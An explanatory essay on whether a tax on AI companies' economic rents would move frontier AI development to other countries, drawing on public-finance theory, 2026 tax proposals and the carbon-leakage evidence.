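# Would taxing AI rents in one country push frontier AI development abroad?

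## Rents, rent taxes and the argument that development would move abroad

An economic rent is a return above the minimum someone needed to undertake an activity. A rent tax aims to take part of that surplus while leaving untouched the normal return, which is the minimum needed for the investment to happen. Economists have long recommended such taxes on land, because taxing land does not reduce the amount of it. Since 2025, politicians, economists and some AI companies have discussed extending the idea, or something loosely like it, to the firms that build the most capable AI models. Those firms may come to earn very large profits while AI reduces demand for human work, and with it the wages that governments rely on for tax revenue. About three quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labour, according to *The future of tax policy* by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood (2026).

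A common objection is that if AI companies can work almost anywhere, a country that taxes them may lose frontier AI development (the research, training and testing that produce the most capable models) to countries that do not. Economists call this leakage, which means an increase in an activity abroad caused by a policy that reduces it at home. If the countries that gain take less care over safety, the tax could also leave the world more exposed to dangerous AI. The strength of this objection depends heavily on the type of tax, because most proposals called an "AI tax" are not rent taxes.

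### Normal return and economic rent

Korinek and Lockwood's more technical paper, *Public finance in the age of AI* (2026), defines the normal return as the risk-adjusted return required to induce a particular investment, and rent as any return above that.

Take a company that spends $10 billion training a model, sells access to it for a year, and then retires it. Ignore the cost of running it. Investors could earn 12% on equally risky projects elsewhere, so the company needs a profit of at least $1.2 billion. If the model brings in $13 billion, the profit is $3 billion, of which $1.2 billion is normal return and $1.8 billion is rent. Now add a weaker project with the same outlay that brings in $11.3 billion. Its profit is $1.3 billion and its rent only $0.1 billion, but it is still worth doing. Three taxes treat the two projects quite differently:

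| Profit in $ billion (investors need 1.20) | Strong project | Weak project |
|---|---|---|
| Before tax | 3.00 | 1.30 |
| After a 50% tax on rent | 2.10 | 1.25 |
| After a 50% tax on all profit, with no allowance for the normal return | 1.50 | 0.65 |
| After a 5% tax on revenue | 2.35 | 0.74 |

Both projects would go ahead under the rent tax, even at a rate of 90%. The other two taxes would stop the weak project. The revenue tax would do so even though it raises less from the strong project ($0.65 billion) than the rent tax does ($0.9 billion). Economists like taxing rents because, in theory, the government can take a large share of them without stopping any investment.

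A company's accounts don't show its normal return, but a cash-flow tax can isolate rent without measuring it. The company deducts its whole outlay immediately, gets no deduction for interest, and pays tax on everything it later takes in. At a rate of 50%, the government in effect puts up $5 billion of the $10 billion and collects half the receipts. On the weak project, the company then invests $5 billion of its own money and gets back $5.65 billion, a return of 13%, exactly as before the tax. In general, if a project costs *I*, brings in *R* a year later and must earn a return *r*, its value today is *R*/(1+*r*) − *I*. A cash-flow tax at rate *t* multiplies that value by (1 − *t*), so a project worth doing before the tax is still worth doing after it.

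But the government must also pay its share of the losses. Korinek and Lockwood regard this symmetry as difficult to achieve in practice, and it matters more in AI than in most industries because the investments are large and many may fail. Suppose four companies each spend $10 billion, three lose everything, and the fourth takes in $44.8 billion. Someone who had backed all four would have put in $40 billion and got back $44.8 billion, a return of 12%. The winner's profit is 348% of its outlay, but economists would call it a quasi-rent, a high return that compensates for earlier risk, because investors could not have expected a rent in advance. Taxing the winner's "excess" profit while giving nothing back to the losers would have made the four companies a bad investment as a group.

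### Where AI rents might come from

Korinek and Lockwood name several possible sources of AI rents. One is market power. If few firms can build frontier models, those firms may be able to charge more than competition would allow. Another is data that no rival can replicate. Makers of computing hardware may also earn monopoly rents on scarce chips. Korinek and Lockwood distinguish a tax on those rents, which would be efficient, from a tax on the companies that buy the chips, which would discourage investment.

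Scarcity alone does not show that a rent will last. Korinek and Lockwood warn that some things look fixed only in the short run, such as rare earth deposits, whose known supply is fixed today but could grow if investment leads to new discoveries. The same caution seems to apply to chips, because high prices now may lead manufacturers to build the next factory.

Suppliers currently earn most of the visible profits. In *34 Ways to Tax AI*, Ramzanali (October 2026) observed that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were unprofitable and so paid no federal corporate income tax, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia earned large profits from AI infrastructure and from products that distribute AI. A company with an accounting loss may still earn rents later if it is spending heavily now on models that will eventually pay off. But because the model developers are unprofitable now, a rent tax enacted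 today would for some years fall mainly on what they hope to earn.

### What the different "AI taxes" fall on

Most of the debate concerns five kinds of measure. An excess profits tax, often called a windfall profits tax, applies to profit above a threshold return. A revenue tax applies to sales, regardless of costs. A token tax applies to the units of text or other data that a model processes and produces. A compute tax applies to chips, data centres or their use. With a public equity stake, the government owns shares in the companies and receives part of their profits.

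Korinek and Lockwood classify such measures by the familiar tax each one resembles. A compute tax is a tax on capital, because people build chips and data centres to earn a return. It raises the cost of a data centre barely worth building as much as that of the most lucrative one. They would therefore avoid it for now and keep it for a hypothetical stage in which autonomous AI systems themselves use much of the economy's output. A token tax or a digital services tax is a consumption tax, which they regard as sound if only final consumers pay it. If businesses also pay it on the AI they use in production, the cost cascades from one firm to the next.

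| Measure | Does it reach rent? | Does it hit the normal return? |
|---|---|---|
| Excess profits tax | Yes | No, if the threshold reflects the risk and losses earn relief |
| Revenue tax | Partly | Yes, where the company cannot pass it on to buyers |
| Token tax | Partly | As for a revenue tax; close to a consumption tax if businesses are exempt |
| Compute tax | Partly | Yes |
| Public equity stake | Yes | Depends on whether the government pays for its shares |

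The effect of a government equity stake on investment depends on how the government acquires it. A government that buys shares at the market price supplies capital like any other investor, and Korinek and Lockwood think such holdings can capture AI's returns without distorting investment. Taking shares without paying for them, however, is a levy on the existing owners. An unforeseen levy cannot undo past investments, but investors will then expect another, which is one reason Korinek and Lockwood consider levies on existing capital impractical.

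The ordinary corporate income tax is already fairly close to a rent tax where companies can deduct investment quickly, and if they can also deduct interest, it can even subsidise debt-financed investment. Part of the dispute is therefore about whether AI needs its own tax. In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, Gordon and Patel accept that taxing a true windfall does not reduce the investment behind it. But they doubt that the present tax system can capture such windfalls, expect any real revenue to be years away, and would rather strengthen the taxation of capital income in general.

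### Who has proposed what

AI companies have been more open to new taxes than one might expect, but they have seldom been specific. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested a token tax in 2025. In January 2026 he wrote that AI could produce inequality extreme enough to justify "a more robust tax policy on basic moral grounds" (quoted in Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes*, 2026). The economic framework in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, calls for new sources of tax revenue if unemployment reaches unprecedented levels, but does not specify them. OpenAI came closest to naming a rent tax. Its April 2026 policy paper listed "targeted measures on sustained AI-driven returns" alongside higher taxes on corporate income and capital gains (reported in Angelo, *Sam Altman's big pitch to fix the big AI mess*, 2026). By July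 its chief executive, Sam Altman, was suggesting that leading AI companies give US sovereign funds 5% of their equity, according to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (2026).

Senator Bernie Sanders's bill of June 2026 would take ten times as much, through a one-time "tax" of 50% of every company with at least $200 million in annual AI revenue, payable in voting shares. The definition covers data centres and computing infrastructure, so it includes Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia as well as the model developers, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026). Companies would also have to cede half of any new equity they issued. This would make the levy a continuing one, because private owners would put up all the new money and keep about half of what it earned. President Trump has also expressed interest in public stakes, according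 to PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes* (2026).

Other American proposals target use or infrastructure. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* surveyed the measures before Congress in August 2026. Representative Greg Casar's bill would tax tokens at a rate tied to unemployment. In an interview that TaxProf Blog reproduced, Casar said the tax would fall on the higher of tokens or AI revenue, so that companies could not escape it by redefining a token. Representative Andrea Salinas proposed a tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour on the electricity large data centres use, which she expects to raise $1.76 billion a year. Senator Ron Wyden's draft would tax the gross receipts of data-centre operators and end their right to deduct investment immediately. None of these is a tax on excess profits, but Ramzanali's list of 34 options includes one, at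 number 23.

No country is known to have enacted a tax aimed at AI rents. In May 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* reported that governments were eager to tax AI but could not say exactly what they would tax. The closest existing measures are taxes on digital sales. Since December 2024, Kenya has charged foreign digital providers an effective 3% of gross revenue, regardless of profit, but this tax applies to streaming and ride-hailing as well as AI. So nobody has observed how frontier developers respond to a rent tax, and evidence on whether development would move abroad has to come from other taxes and industries.

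### The leakage argument in five premises

Politicians usually make the case in a sentence. "If you start to tax it, you slow it down, and it goes elsewhere," Senator Mike Rounds told Roll Call, adding a preference for having decisions about AI made in America and not in China. Spelled out, with the concern for safety included, the argument needs five premises:

1. The tax changes the reward for locating or investing in the country that levies it.
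2. The work can move abroad, or developers abroad can replace it.
3. Foreign rivals do in fact pick it up.
4. They do it less safely.
5. Only joint action by several countries can prevent this.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, makes the economic part of the case most flatly. Its *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* claims that an AI tax would not hinder global AI development and would only direct investment and innovation elsewhere. Taken literally, that is a leakage rate (the increase abroad divided by the decrease at home) of 100%. ITIF's evidence is that AI firms have begun looking for data-centre sites in Brazil, Mexico and other countries, but by its own account those firms are reacting to American policymakers' resistance to construction, not to a tax. The tax ITIF opposes is also one on computing power, which hits the normal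 return on every data centre, so the argument does not carry over unchanged to a tax that spares that return.

Much the same is true of the tax analyst Adam Michel, who writes in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* that under heavy taxation AI development "wouldn't stop; it would just shift offshore". He is discussing taxes on AI spending at rates near 100%. On rents, his position is close to that of Korinek and Lockwood. He writes that a neutral tax system would exempt the normal return and tax anything above it at the same rate as wages. But he objects that existing taxes on corporate profits and shareholders, which together reach a top federal rate of roughly 40%, already do this. Tax Foundation analysts, whom Leddy cites, likewise warn that ending immediate deductions for data centres could drive the centres overseas, and recommend taxing the resulting profits instead.

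So the best-known versions of the argument are about taxes that make AI investment less profitable at the margin. A rent tax does not do that, but it can still affect which country a company chooses. In the example above, the company keeps $2.1 billion from the strong project after a 50% rent tax, but would keep $3 billion if it could run the identical project from an untaxed country. For a rent tax, the first premise has to depend on this difference between countries, and it holds only for rent that the company can move abroad.

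The premise about safety has less support in this debate than the economic ones. ITIF and Michel worry about American leadership, investment and jobs, and neither claims that foreign developers would be more careless. Rounds's remark about China comes closer to that claim, though it too is about who makes the decisions.

Some supporters of taxing AI companies partly agree that joint action is needed. Human Rights Watch argues that a country acting alone can achieve little, citing Kenya, where digital levies raised about $12 million in a fiscal year. But its reasons are weak enforcement against foreign firms and the threat of American retaliation, and it does not mention laboratories leaving. The need for joint action is also easy to overstate. Governments already coordinate to some degree through the global minimum tax, which sets a 15% floor on the tax rate for large multinationals' profits.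 A single country could also choose a customer-based tax, which depends on where the buyer is, so a company cannot avoid it by moving its researchers.

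## What leakage means and what carbon pricing shows about it

The claim that an AI tax would only send development elsewhere depends on the ratio of the increase in development abroad to the decrease at home. Economists have spent about two decades estimating the equivalent ratio for carbon dioxide emissions. When a country puts a price on carbon, its steel and cement makers face higher costs while many foreign plants pay nothing, so production and its emissions may move abroad. Opponents of carbon pricing have long made this argument, and carbon prices have now been in place long enough to compare the predictions with what happened.

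### The leakage rate

The leakage rate counts only the changes that the policy causes. If *H* is the amount of an activity at home and *F* the amount abroad, then

*L* = (*F* with the policy − *F* without it) ÷ (*H* without the policy − *H* with it)

"Without" means in the same year if the government had not acted, which may differ a good deal from the year before. *Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses* (Branger and Quirion, 2013) applies this formula to carbon emissions.

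Suppose that after a tax takes effect, the computing used to train AI models falls from 100 units to 90 at home and rises from 40 to 43 abroad. If neither figure would have changed without the tax, the leakage rate is 3/10, or 30%. The increase abroad offsets three of the ten units lost at home, and the world total falls from 140 to 133. But if foreign computing would have reached 42 units without the tax, the tax caused only one of the three extra units, and the rate is 10%. If home computing would also have grown, to 110 units, the tax removed 20 units and the rate is 5%. An observer would see the same figures before and after the tax in all three cases. Because AI is growing so fast, the estimated leakage rate depends mostly on how much growth the observer assumes would have happened without the tax.

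A leakage rate above 100% means that the world total rises, and a negative rate means that the activity falls abroad as well as at home. Between those extremes, people disagree about how much leakage is too much. Resources for the Future's *Leakage in Climate Policy Discourse* compares two policies that each cut emissions by 100 tonnes at home. One adds 95 tonnes abroad, and few politicians would defend it. The other adds 20 or 30, so it loses efficiency but still does significant good. It could still be rejected if the debate focuses on whether leakage exists rather than how much there is.

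The ratio can also mislead when the decrease at home is small. Misch and Wingender (2021), in *Revisiting Carbon Leakage*, point out that if a policy has no effect on domestic emissions, the estimated leakage rate could take almost any value. This problem is acute for a pure rent tax, which should stop very little work outright, so that most of the work leaving the country should reappear elsewhere. The leakage rate could then be close to 100% even if the tax moved very little work. If home compute fell by 0.5 units and foreign compute rose by 0.4, the rate would be 80%, even though less than half a unit out of 140 had moved. For a rent tax, the amount that moves is therefore more informative than the rate.

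Leakage is different from profit shifting. A developer might sell the rights to its model to a subsidiary in a low-tax country, and the subsidiary would then collect the licence fees. Reported profit moves and the treasury loses revenue, but the researchers and data centres stay where they were. Training compute remains at 100 and 40, so leakage is zero. A fall in taxable profit after a tax is therefore not evidence that development has moved abroad.

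Leakage also excludes work that stops altogether. In the 30% case, seven of the ten lost units do not reappear anywhere. A finance minister who wants investment will count all ten as a loss, while someone worried about foreign rivals should count only three. Resources for the Future makes a similar distinction in climate policy between leakage of carbon and leakage of production or investment. It notes that people often conflate the two because doing so gives an environmental justification for protecting domestic industry. Opponents of AI taxes could do the same. Lost investment may be a good reason to oppose a tax, but it does not show that risky work has moved to a less careful country.

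### How carbon leaks

In *The case for a Carbon Border Adjustment*, Cameron and Baudry (2022) trace carbon leakage through competition, energy markets and innovation. Competition causes leakage in both the short run and the long run. In the short run, domestic companies lose sales. If making a tonne of steel releases two tonnes of carbon dioxide and the carbon price is €20 a tonne, a domestic producer's cost rises by €40 per tonne of steel. Some buyers at home and in export markets switch to foreign steel, and foreign mills produce and emit more to supply them.

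In the long run, companies move their investments. A steelmaker may keep its existing mill running but build the next one abroad. Cameron and Baudry describe an early model by Markusen and colleagues in which companies relocate once the burden of a policy exceeds the fixed cost of moving, and many may then leave at once. If that is right, leakage has a threshold. A low carbon price might cause almost no companies to move, so evidence from low prices would be a poor guide to what happens at high ones.

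Leakage through energy markets can happen without any firm moving or losing customers. When a large region burns less coal, oil and gas, world prices fall, and users elsewhere burn more. The size of this effect depends mainly on how suppliers respond to lower prices. Leakage is high if they keep producing the same amount, because the price falls until someone buys it all, and low if they cut production. Estimates vary widely. Cameron and Baudry cite one study that estimates leakage through this channel at 60 to 70% for a tighter European policy, and another in which leakage through all channels stays below about 15%.

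Nobody has measured the energy effect directly, because no climate policy has yet reduced fuel demand sharply enough. The closest evidence comes from the American shale boom, when cheap gas pushed coal out of the domestic market after 2010. American producers exported coal they could no longer sell at home, which Cameron and Baudry take as a sign that leakage for coal could reach 100%. That seems too strong, because in the study they cite, American coal displaced other exporters' coal and total international coal trade barely changed, so foreign users may not have burned more.

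Innovation can reduce leakage. A carbon price gives companies a reason to develop cleaner methods, those methods spread to countries without a carbon price, and foreign plants that adopt them emit less. If this effect is large enough, leakage becomes negative. Gerlagh and Kuik found this in a simulation where technology spread only moderately between countries. However, the evidence is weaker for each later step. Cameron and Baudry describe a study by Calel, which found that British companies covered by the European carbon market increased their low-carbon patenting and research by 20 to 30% compared with companies outside it. But only about 22% of the green patents transferred from members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, went to countries outside it, and three quarters of those went to China. Cameron and Baudry found no studies of whether the transferred technology then reduced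 emissions.

### What models predicted

Most predictions of carbon leakage come from computable general equilibrium models, which simulate the world economy and let prices adjust until supply matches demand in every market. A researcher runs the model once with a carbon price in one region and once without it, then compares foreign emissions in the two runs. The run without the carbon price shows what would have happened without the policy, which can't be observed in the real world, but the results are only as reliable as the model's assumptions.

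Branger and Quirion gathered 310 such estimates from 25 studies dated 2004 to 2012, some of which used simpler models of single industries. Without any measure against leakage, the estimates typically ranged from 5% to 25%, with a mean of 14% and a maximum of 41%. With a border adjustment (a charge on the carbon in imports that matches the domestic carbon price), the mean was 6%. They then used regression to separate the effects of different assumptions. Leakage was about 3.4 percentage points higher in runs where buyers switched easily between domestic and foreign goods than in those where they switched reluctantly. It was about 7 points lower when countries producing 71% of world emissions acted together than when Europe, with 15%, acted alone. About half of the variation remained unexplained, mostly because of differences between the models.

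*Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026), a newer review, covers a wider range of models and reports higher figures. It draws on 64 studies of markets in which companies trade a limited number of emission permits. The 25 modelling studies with comparable results predicted leakage of between −8% and 90%, with a mean of 27%. Chen and colleagues call that mean illustrative and warn against applying it elsewhere. They also found a stronger benefit from joint action, with each additional ten percentage points of world emissions covered by the policy lowering predicted leakage by about 4.7 points. In one of the models they reviewed, leakage through competition fell from 28% to 3% when China joined the European Union's effort.

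Other things equal, Branger and Quirion's review found leakage 6 points higher in general equilibrium models than in narrower ones, while Chen and colleagues' review found it 17 points lower. The likely reason is that the two reviews included different kinds of narrower models. Most of the single-industry models in the older review left out the effect of cheaper fuel, whereas many in the newer one focused on energy, where leakage tends to be large. An average across models therefore depends heavily on which industries researchers chose to study.

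Some modeling assumptions can push the leakage rate above 100%. Most models assume many competing producers whose goods differ somewhat by country. Babiker instead assumed a few large producers, interchangeable products and economies of scale, so output became cheaper to produce as it concentrated abroad. Leakage then reached as much as 130%, according to Misch and Wingender.

### What researchers found afterwards

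For many years, carbon prices were low and varied little, which made their effects hard to detect. Misch and Wingender, writing for the International Monetary Fund, therefore studied energy prices, which differ far more between countries, largely because of taxes. Their data covered 38 countries and 21 sectors from 2005 to 2015. They excluded changes that affected a whole country or a whole sector in a given year, then compared the remaining changes in energy prices with those in emissions and trade. When energy prices in a sector rose by 10%, its emissions fell by about 5% and the carbon embodied in its exports by about 3%. The carbon embodied in imports hardly changed.

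Misch and Wingender converted these responses into leakage rates by assuming that consumption abroad stays the same, so foreign producers must replace every tonne of lost exports and supply any additional imports. For the United States, the carbon in exports equalled about 9% of industrial emissions and the carbon in imports about 36%. The US leakage rate is therefore (0.32 × 9% + 0.016 × 36%) ÷ 0.52, or roughly 7%. The same calculation gives 14% for China, 15% for 15 western European countries taken together, and 44% for Luxembourg. The average across countries is 25%.

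The calculation applies the same responses to every country, so these differences come entirely from how much each country trades relative to what it emits. The American rate is low because the country exports little carbon, so it isn't evidence of how willing American companies are to leave. The same calculation would give a much higher rate for an industry that sold most of its output abroad. The estimates leave out cheaper fuel, which would raise them, and the spread of technology, which would lower them.

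Two OECD studies find similar averages using different methods. Teusch, D'Arcangelo and colleagues (2024), in *Does carbon leakage through international trade reduce the effectiveness of carbon pricing*, used satellite data to track emissions from individual cement and steel plants in 140 countries. Each additional dollar on the carbon price reduced a plant's emissions by 1.3%, and increased imports offset about 13% of the reduction. Hemmerlé, Kruse and Pisu, in *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, examined 14 manufacturing sectors in 49 countries between 2000 and 2020. Mean leakage was 14% but the median was only about 3%, so a few sectors in small trading economies account for much of the average. Carbon taxes and permit markets increased both the volume of imports and the carbon emitted per unit imported, while support for clean technology tended to make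 imports cleaner.

Data on individual companies are even more reassuring. In *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change*, Colmer, Martin and colleagues (2024) matched French manufacturers in the European Union's carbon market with similar French companies outside it, and compared the two groups' changes after the market opened in 2005. The regulated companies cut emissions by 14 to 16% relative to the others, with no detectable loss of output or jobs. If they had outsourced their dirtiest work, their imports of materials, or the carbon in those imports, should have risen. Colmer and colleagues found no such rise and concluded that the companies had instead invested in cleaner equipment.

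The main contrary finding comes from a European Central Bank working paper, *Benefits and costs of the ETS in the EU*. Böning, Di Nino and Folger (2023) compared regulated European industries with the same industries elsewhere from 2000 to 2016. They found that emissions rose outside the European Union by more than they fell inside it, and interpreted this as leakage. But foreign steel emissions, for example, could have risen after 2005 for other reasons, such as growing local demand, just as foreign compute in the worked example would have reached 42 units anyway. Böning and colleagues allow for differing trends between countries and sectors, but they cannot trace specific foreign emissions to a European company or customer, so their result is weaker evidence than the French comparison.

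Chen and colleagues combined the most reliable of these after-the-fact studies according to what each had measured:

| What researchers measured | Studies | Pooled effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| International trade in goods | 3 | 0.03 | −0.03 to 0.09 |
| Electricity trade between US states | 4 | 0.22 | −0.03 to 0.46 |
| Emissions moved within a company group | 4 | 0.04 | −0.02 to 0.10 |
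| Investment outside the regulated area | 4 | 1.07 | 0.54 to 1.59 |

Investment is the only category in which the pooled effect is clearly different from zero. These effects are not leakage rates, so 1.07 does not mean 107%. The investment studies, for example, often counted new subsidiaries rather than tonnes of carbon.

Much of the evidence on investment comes from China, where several regions ran trial carbon markets. Companies covered by the trials began investing in other Chinese regions and abroad within about three years, although the carbon price averaged only $5 a tonne. Moving to another province is easier than moving to another country, so this probably overstates how readily companies would move abroad. The evidence of leakage from Europe is weaker. Chen and colleagues count studies of Italian and German multinationals as evidence of leakage, but Cameron and Baudry call the effect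 relatively small. In *Designing Effective Carbon Border Adjustment with Minimal Information Requirements*, Campolmi, Fadinger and colleagues (2024) conclude from much the same research that the European carbon market has not caused significant investment leakage. According to Chen and colleagues, investment responded most in industries that trade heavily and in those that can move easily or need less capital.

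### Why the predictions were higher

After-the-fact studies of trade and of company groups mostly found less leakage than the models predicted, partly because the two kinds of research measure different things. Models of the whole economy include the extra coal that foreign power stations burn when coal becomes cheaper, which a study of French factories cannot detect. But Chen and colleagues note that modellers often assume that capital cannot cross borders, so their models miss any leakage from the relocation of investment, which later studies did find.

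Many modellers also assumed a far stricter policy than the European carbon market, which supplies much of the evidence. They imposed a uniform carbon price on a whole economy, with no exemptions. In the European market, companies must hand in one allowance for each tonne they emit, but governments gave away 95% of the allowances in the first phase, from 2005 to 2007, and 90% in the second, from 2008 to 2012. Prices were also low. The price of first-phase allowances briefly rose above €30 but fell almost to zero by the end of 2007, and for most of the second phase the price was between €8 and €15.

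Low carbon prices could hide leakage if companies move only once the burden passes a threshold, and small effects are hard to separate from recessions and shifts in demand. Misch and Wingender believe that low prices biased earlier estimates downwards for such reasons. That cannot fully explain the low estimates, because investment moved in China at $5 a tonne. In the models that Chen and colleagues reviewed, a higher carbon price was not associated with a higher leakage rate. But the amount of leakage can grow even if the rate stays the same, and the European price has since passed €100. Campolmi and colleagues simulated a rise from $15 to $105 and found that it reduced world emissions by only 0.85%. Tariffs and export subsidies that cancelled the resulting shifts in trade would increase the reduction to 1.28%, so in that model the shifts prevent about a third of the reduction Europe could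 achieve.

Free allowances reduce a company's total carbon bill, but not the cost of emitting another tonne. Take a steel mill that emits a million tonnes a year when an allowance costs €20. Without free allowances, it would pay €20 million. With 95% of its allowances free, it pays €1 million. Each additional tonne still costs it €20, because it must either buy another allowance or give up the chance to sell one it already has. In theory, therefore, the mill has the same reason to cut emissions, and to raise its prices, as if it had paid for every allowance. But the smaller total bill matters when the owner decides where to build the next mill. Cameron and Baudry make this distinction, though they also cite evidence that companies respond less to allowances they received for free than the theory implies.

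### How far the carbon evidence applies to AI

A pure rent tax should not cause leakage through lost sales, the first way in which carbon leaks. Let *R*(*q*) be a company's revenue from selling *q* units and *C*(*q*) its full costs, including the normal return. A rent tax at rate *t* leaves the company with (1 − *t*)(*R*(*q*) − *C*(*q*)). The same quantity maximizes this at every tax rate below 100%, so the company has no reason to sell less or charge more, and its customers have no reason to switch to a foreign model. A carbon price of *p* per tonne on a product that releases *e* tonnes per unit leaves the company with *R*(*q*) − *C*(*q*) − *peq*, which is largest at a lower quantity.

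Most of the percentages in the carbon studies describe this shift in trade, so they are close to irrelevant to a rent tax. They would be relevant to a token tax or a revenue tax that domestic developers pay and their foreign competitors don't. Even then, the average of 14% could be too low, because frontier AI has few producers and very large fixed costs, and so fits Babiker's assumptions better than those of the typical carbon model.

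The movement of investment is a better parallel, because a carbon price and a rent tax can both make the same project more profitable in another country. Investment is also where researchers found the clearest response to carbon markets. But the European part of that evidence comes from a policy designed in the opposite way to a rent tax. Free allowances removed most of a company's total carbon bill but left it facing the full cost of each additional tonne it emitted. A rent tax doesn't raise the cost of producing an additional unit, but it may take a large share of the total surplus, and companies look at the total when they compare countries. The most reassuring European results therefore don't show that AI companies would stay, because free allowances largely removed the one pressure to relocate that a rent tax would create.

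A compute tax can cause leakage by making chips cheaper abroad, much as a carbon price can by making fuel cheaper. Suppose chipmakers can supply only enough chips for 140 units of training a year, and the tax reduces demand at home by ten units. The price of chips then falls until foreign developers buy the chips for those ten units, and leakage is 100% even though no company has moved. If chipmakers reduced production instead, leakage would be smaller, as it is when coal mines cut output. A pure rent tax would not lower chip prices in this way, because developers that stay would want as many chips as before.

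The analogy also fails because training compute does not measure harm the way carbon emissions do. A tonne of carbon dioxide causes the same warming wherever it is released, so a carbon price reduces warming as long as the leakage rate is below 100%. That rate already includes any extra emissions from production moving to dirtier plants. But the same ten units of compute may be riskier in a careless laboratory than in a careful one, and a leakage rate calculated from compute would be the same in both cases.

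AI technology also spreads abroad, but with less predictable consequences. A carbon price makes clean methods more profitable, so the technology that spreads tends to reduce emissions. A rent tax does not favour safe methods over merely powerful ones, so there is no reason to expect the same benefit. Public support for safety research that foreign developers could adopt would be closer to the clean-technology policies that made imports cleaner in the study by Hemmerlé and colleagues.

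AI knowledge is also much easier to copy than a steel mill. Foreign developers can read published research and download open-weight models, whose parameters are public. If they depend heavily on work done in the taxing country, a tax that slowed this work could slow them too. For example, if home compute fell from 100 to 90 units and foreign compute fell from 40 to 39, the leakage rate would be −10%. Foreign developers could also catch up by copying better methods and using them on the same 40 units of compute. The measured leakage rate would then be zero, even though the taxing country's lead had shrunk.

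## When a tax on rents gives a firm reason to move

In a closed economy, a pure rent tax does not stop any worthwhile investment. But if a company can choose between countries, the tax can affect where it invests, because the company compares the profit it would keep after tax in each country, including any rent.

### How companies compare countries

*The impact of the global minimum tax on incentives for business location* (Bares, Devereux and colleagues, 2026) separates three decisions that taxes influence: where a multinational invests, how much it invests there, and how much of the profit it reports in a tax haven. How much it invests depends on the tax on the last dollar that is barely worth investing, which is zero under a pure rent tax. Where it invests depends on the effective average tax rate, the share of the project's whole value that goes in tax. If a project is worth *x* before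 tax in one country and *y* in another, the company compares *x*(1 − *a*) with *y*(1 − *b*), where *a* and *b* are the two countries' effective average tax rates.

The average tax rate rises with profitability. Devereux and Griffith (2003), in *Evaluating Tax Policy for Location Decisions*, express it as a weighted average of the tax rate on a barely worthwhile investment and an adjusted statutory rate, with weights that depend on the project's profitability. In the earlier example of two $10 billion AI models, a company facing a 50% rent tax would pay $0.05 billion on the weaker model's $1.3 billion profit, or about 4%. It would pay $0.9 billion on the stronger model's $3 billion profit, or 30%, and close to 50% on an extremely profitable model. A rent tax thus gives a company a strong reason to move a lucrative project but almost no reason to move a marginal one.

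*Taxing Multinationals* (Devereux and Hubbard, 2003) shows that a cash-flow tax can change where a company produces, even though it doesn't change how much the company produces once it has chosen a place. In the model, a company sells in a foreign market where it has one identical competitor. It can produce at home and pay to ship each unit, or produce abroad and pay a fixed set-up cost, which includes learning the local law and finding suppliers. With the demand and cost figures that Devereux and Hubbard use, and a competitor that exports, an untaxed company would produce abroad if setting up there cost less than 0.56 in the model's units. If the home country levies a 50% cash-flow tax and exempts foreign income, and the foreign country levies nothing, the same formula gives a limit of 0.78. The company would therefore spend up to 40% more on setting up abroad to avoid the tax.

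Other rent taxes have the same weakness. An allowance for corporate equity, for example, lets companies deduct a normal return on their shareholders' money each year. Devereux (2012), in *Issues in the Design of Taxes on Corporate Profit*, concludes that such an allowance would broadly stop the tax system from influencing how much companies invest and how they finance that investment, but it would still influence where they invest and report their profits.

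### Location-specific and mobile rent

How much a country can tax a project without losing it depends on how much of the rent the company would lose by leaving. *The Use and Abuse of Location-Specific Rent* (Kane and Kern, 2023) defines location-specific rent as a return above what the owner of a resource requires to use it in a particular place. This definition compares using the resource there with using it elsewhere, whereas the ordinary definition of rent compares investing with not investing. Most projects earn both location-specific rent and mobile rent, which the company could still earn after leaving.

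Even the rent from an oil field, the textbook case of location-specific rent, can be partly mobile. The oil can't move, but the company may have a drilling method that works equally well in other fields. Suppose the field yields a rent of 100, and the company could earn 20 after tax by using its engineers and method elsewhere. The government can take up to 80. If it tries to take 90, the company leaves, and the government must find another operator, who may extract the oil less efficiently.

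A patent is close to the opposite case. *Ownership of intellectual property and corporate taxation* (Griffith, Miller and O'Connell, 2014) explains that a company can register a patent in one country, do the research in a second, use the technology in a third and have its headquarters in a fourth. A subsidiary in a low-tax country might pay a sister company elsewhere to do the research, at cost plus a modest margin. Because the subsidiary bears the financial risk, it collects whatever the invention earns beyond that payment. Over two decades, there was a sixfold rise in the share of British groups' patent applications made through foreign subsidiaries in countries where none of the research took place.

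Yet companies don't always hold their patents where taxes are lowest. Tax havens accounted for fewer than 0.5% of applications to the European Patent Office between 2001 and 2005. Griffith and colleagues suggest that one reason is anti-avoidance rules, which tax income earned in havens at the parent company's home rate. Companies may also value strong legal protection, or prefer to keep a patent near the researchers who produced it.

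Whether a rent is mobile also depends on which country taxes it. The same rent can be mobile for the country where the work is done and location-specific for the country where the customers are. Shaviro (2020), in *Mobile Intellectual Property and the Shift in International Tax Policy*, imagines a novelist who writes in Tagalog without leaving New York and sells the books only in the Philippines. If New York raised its taxes, the novelist could write elsewhere without losing readers. If the Philippines taxed the sales, moving would not avoid the tax, because the readers would still be there.

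A finished AI model is more like a patent or a novel than an oil field. It is a large file of numbers, so its owner can run a copy in a foreign data centre as easily as sell the rights abroad. But leakage depends on where the company will develop its next model, and the ownership of the last one has little effect on that.

The rent from a cluster of AI researchers is harder to classify as location-specific or mobile. A company in a cluster can hire people who already know the work, and its staff pick up ideas from people at nearby companies. Economists call this advantage agglomeration. A company that moves away by itself loses most of this advantage, so for that company the resulting rent is location-specific. If all the companies left together, they could rebuild the cluster elsewhere and keep the rent.

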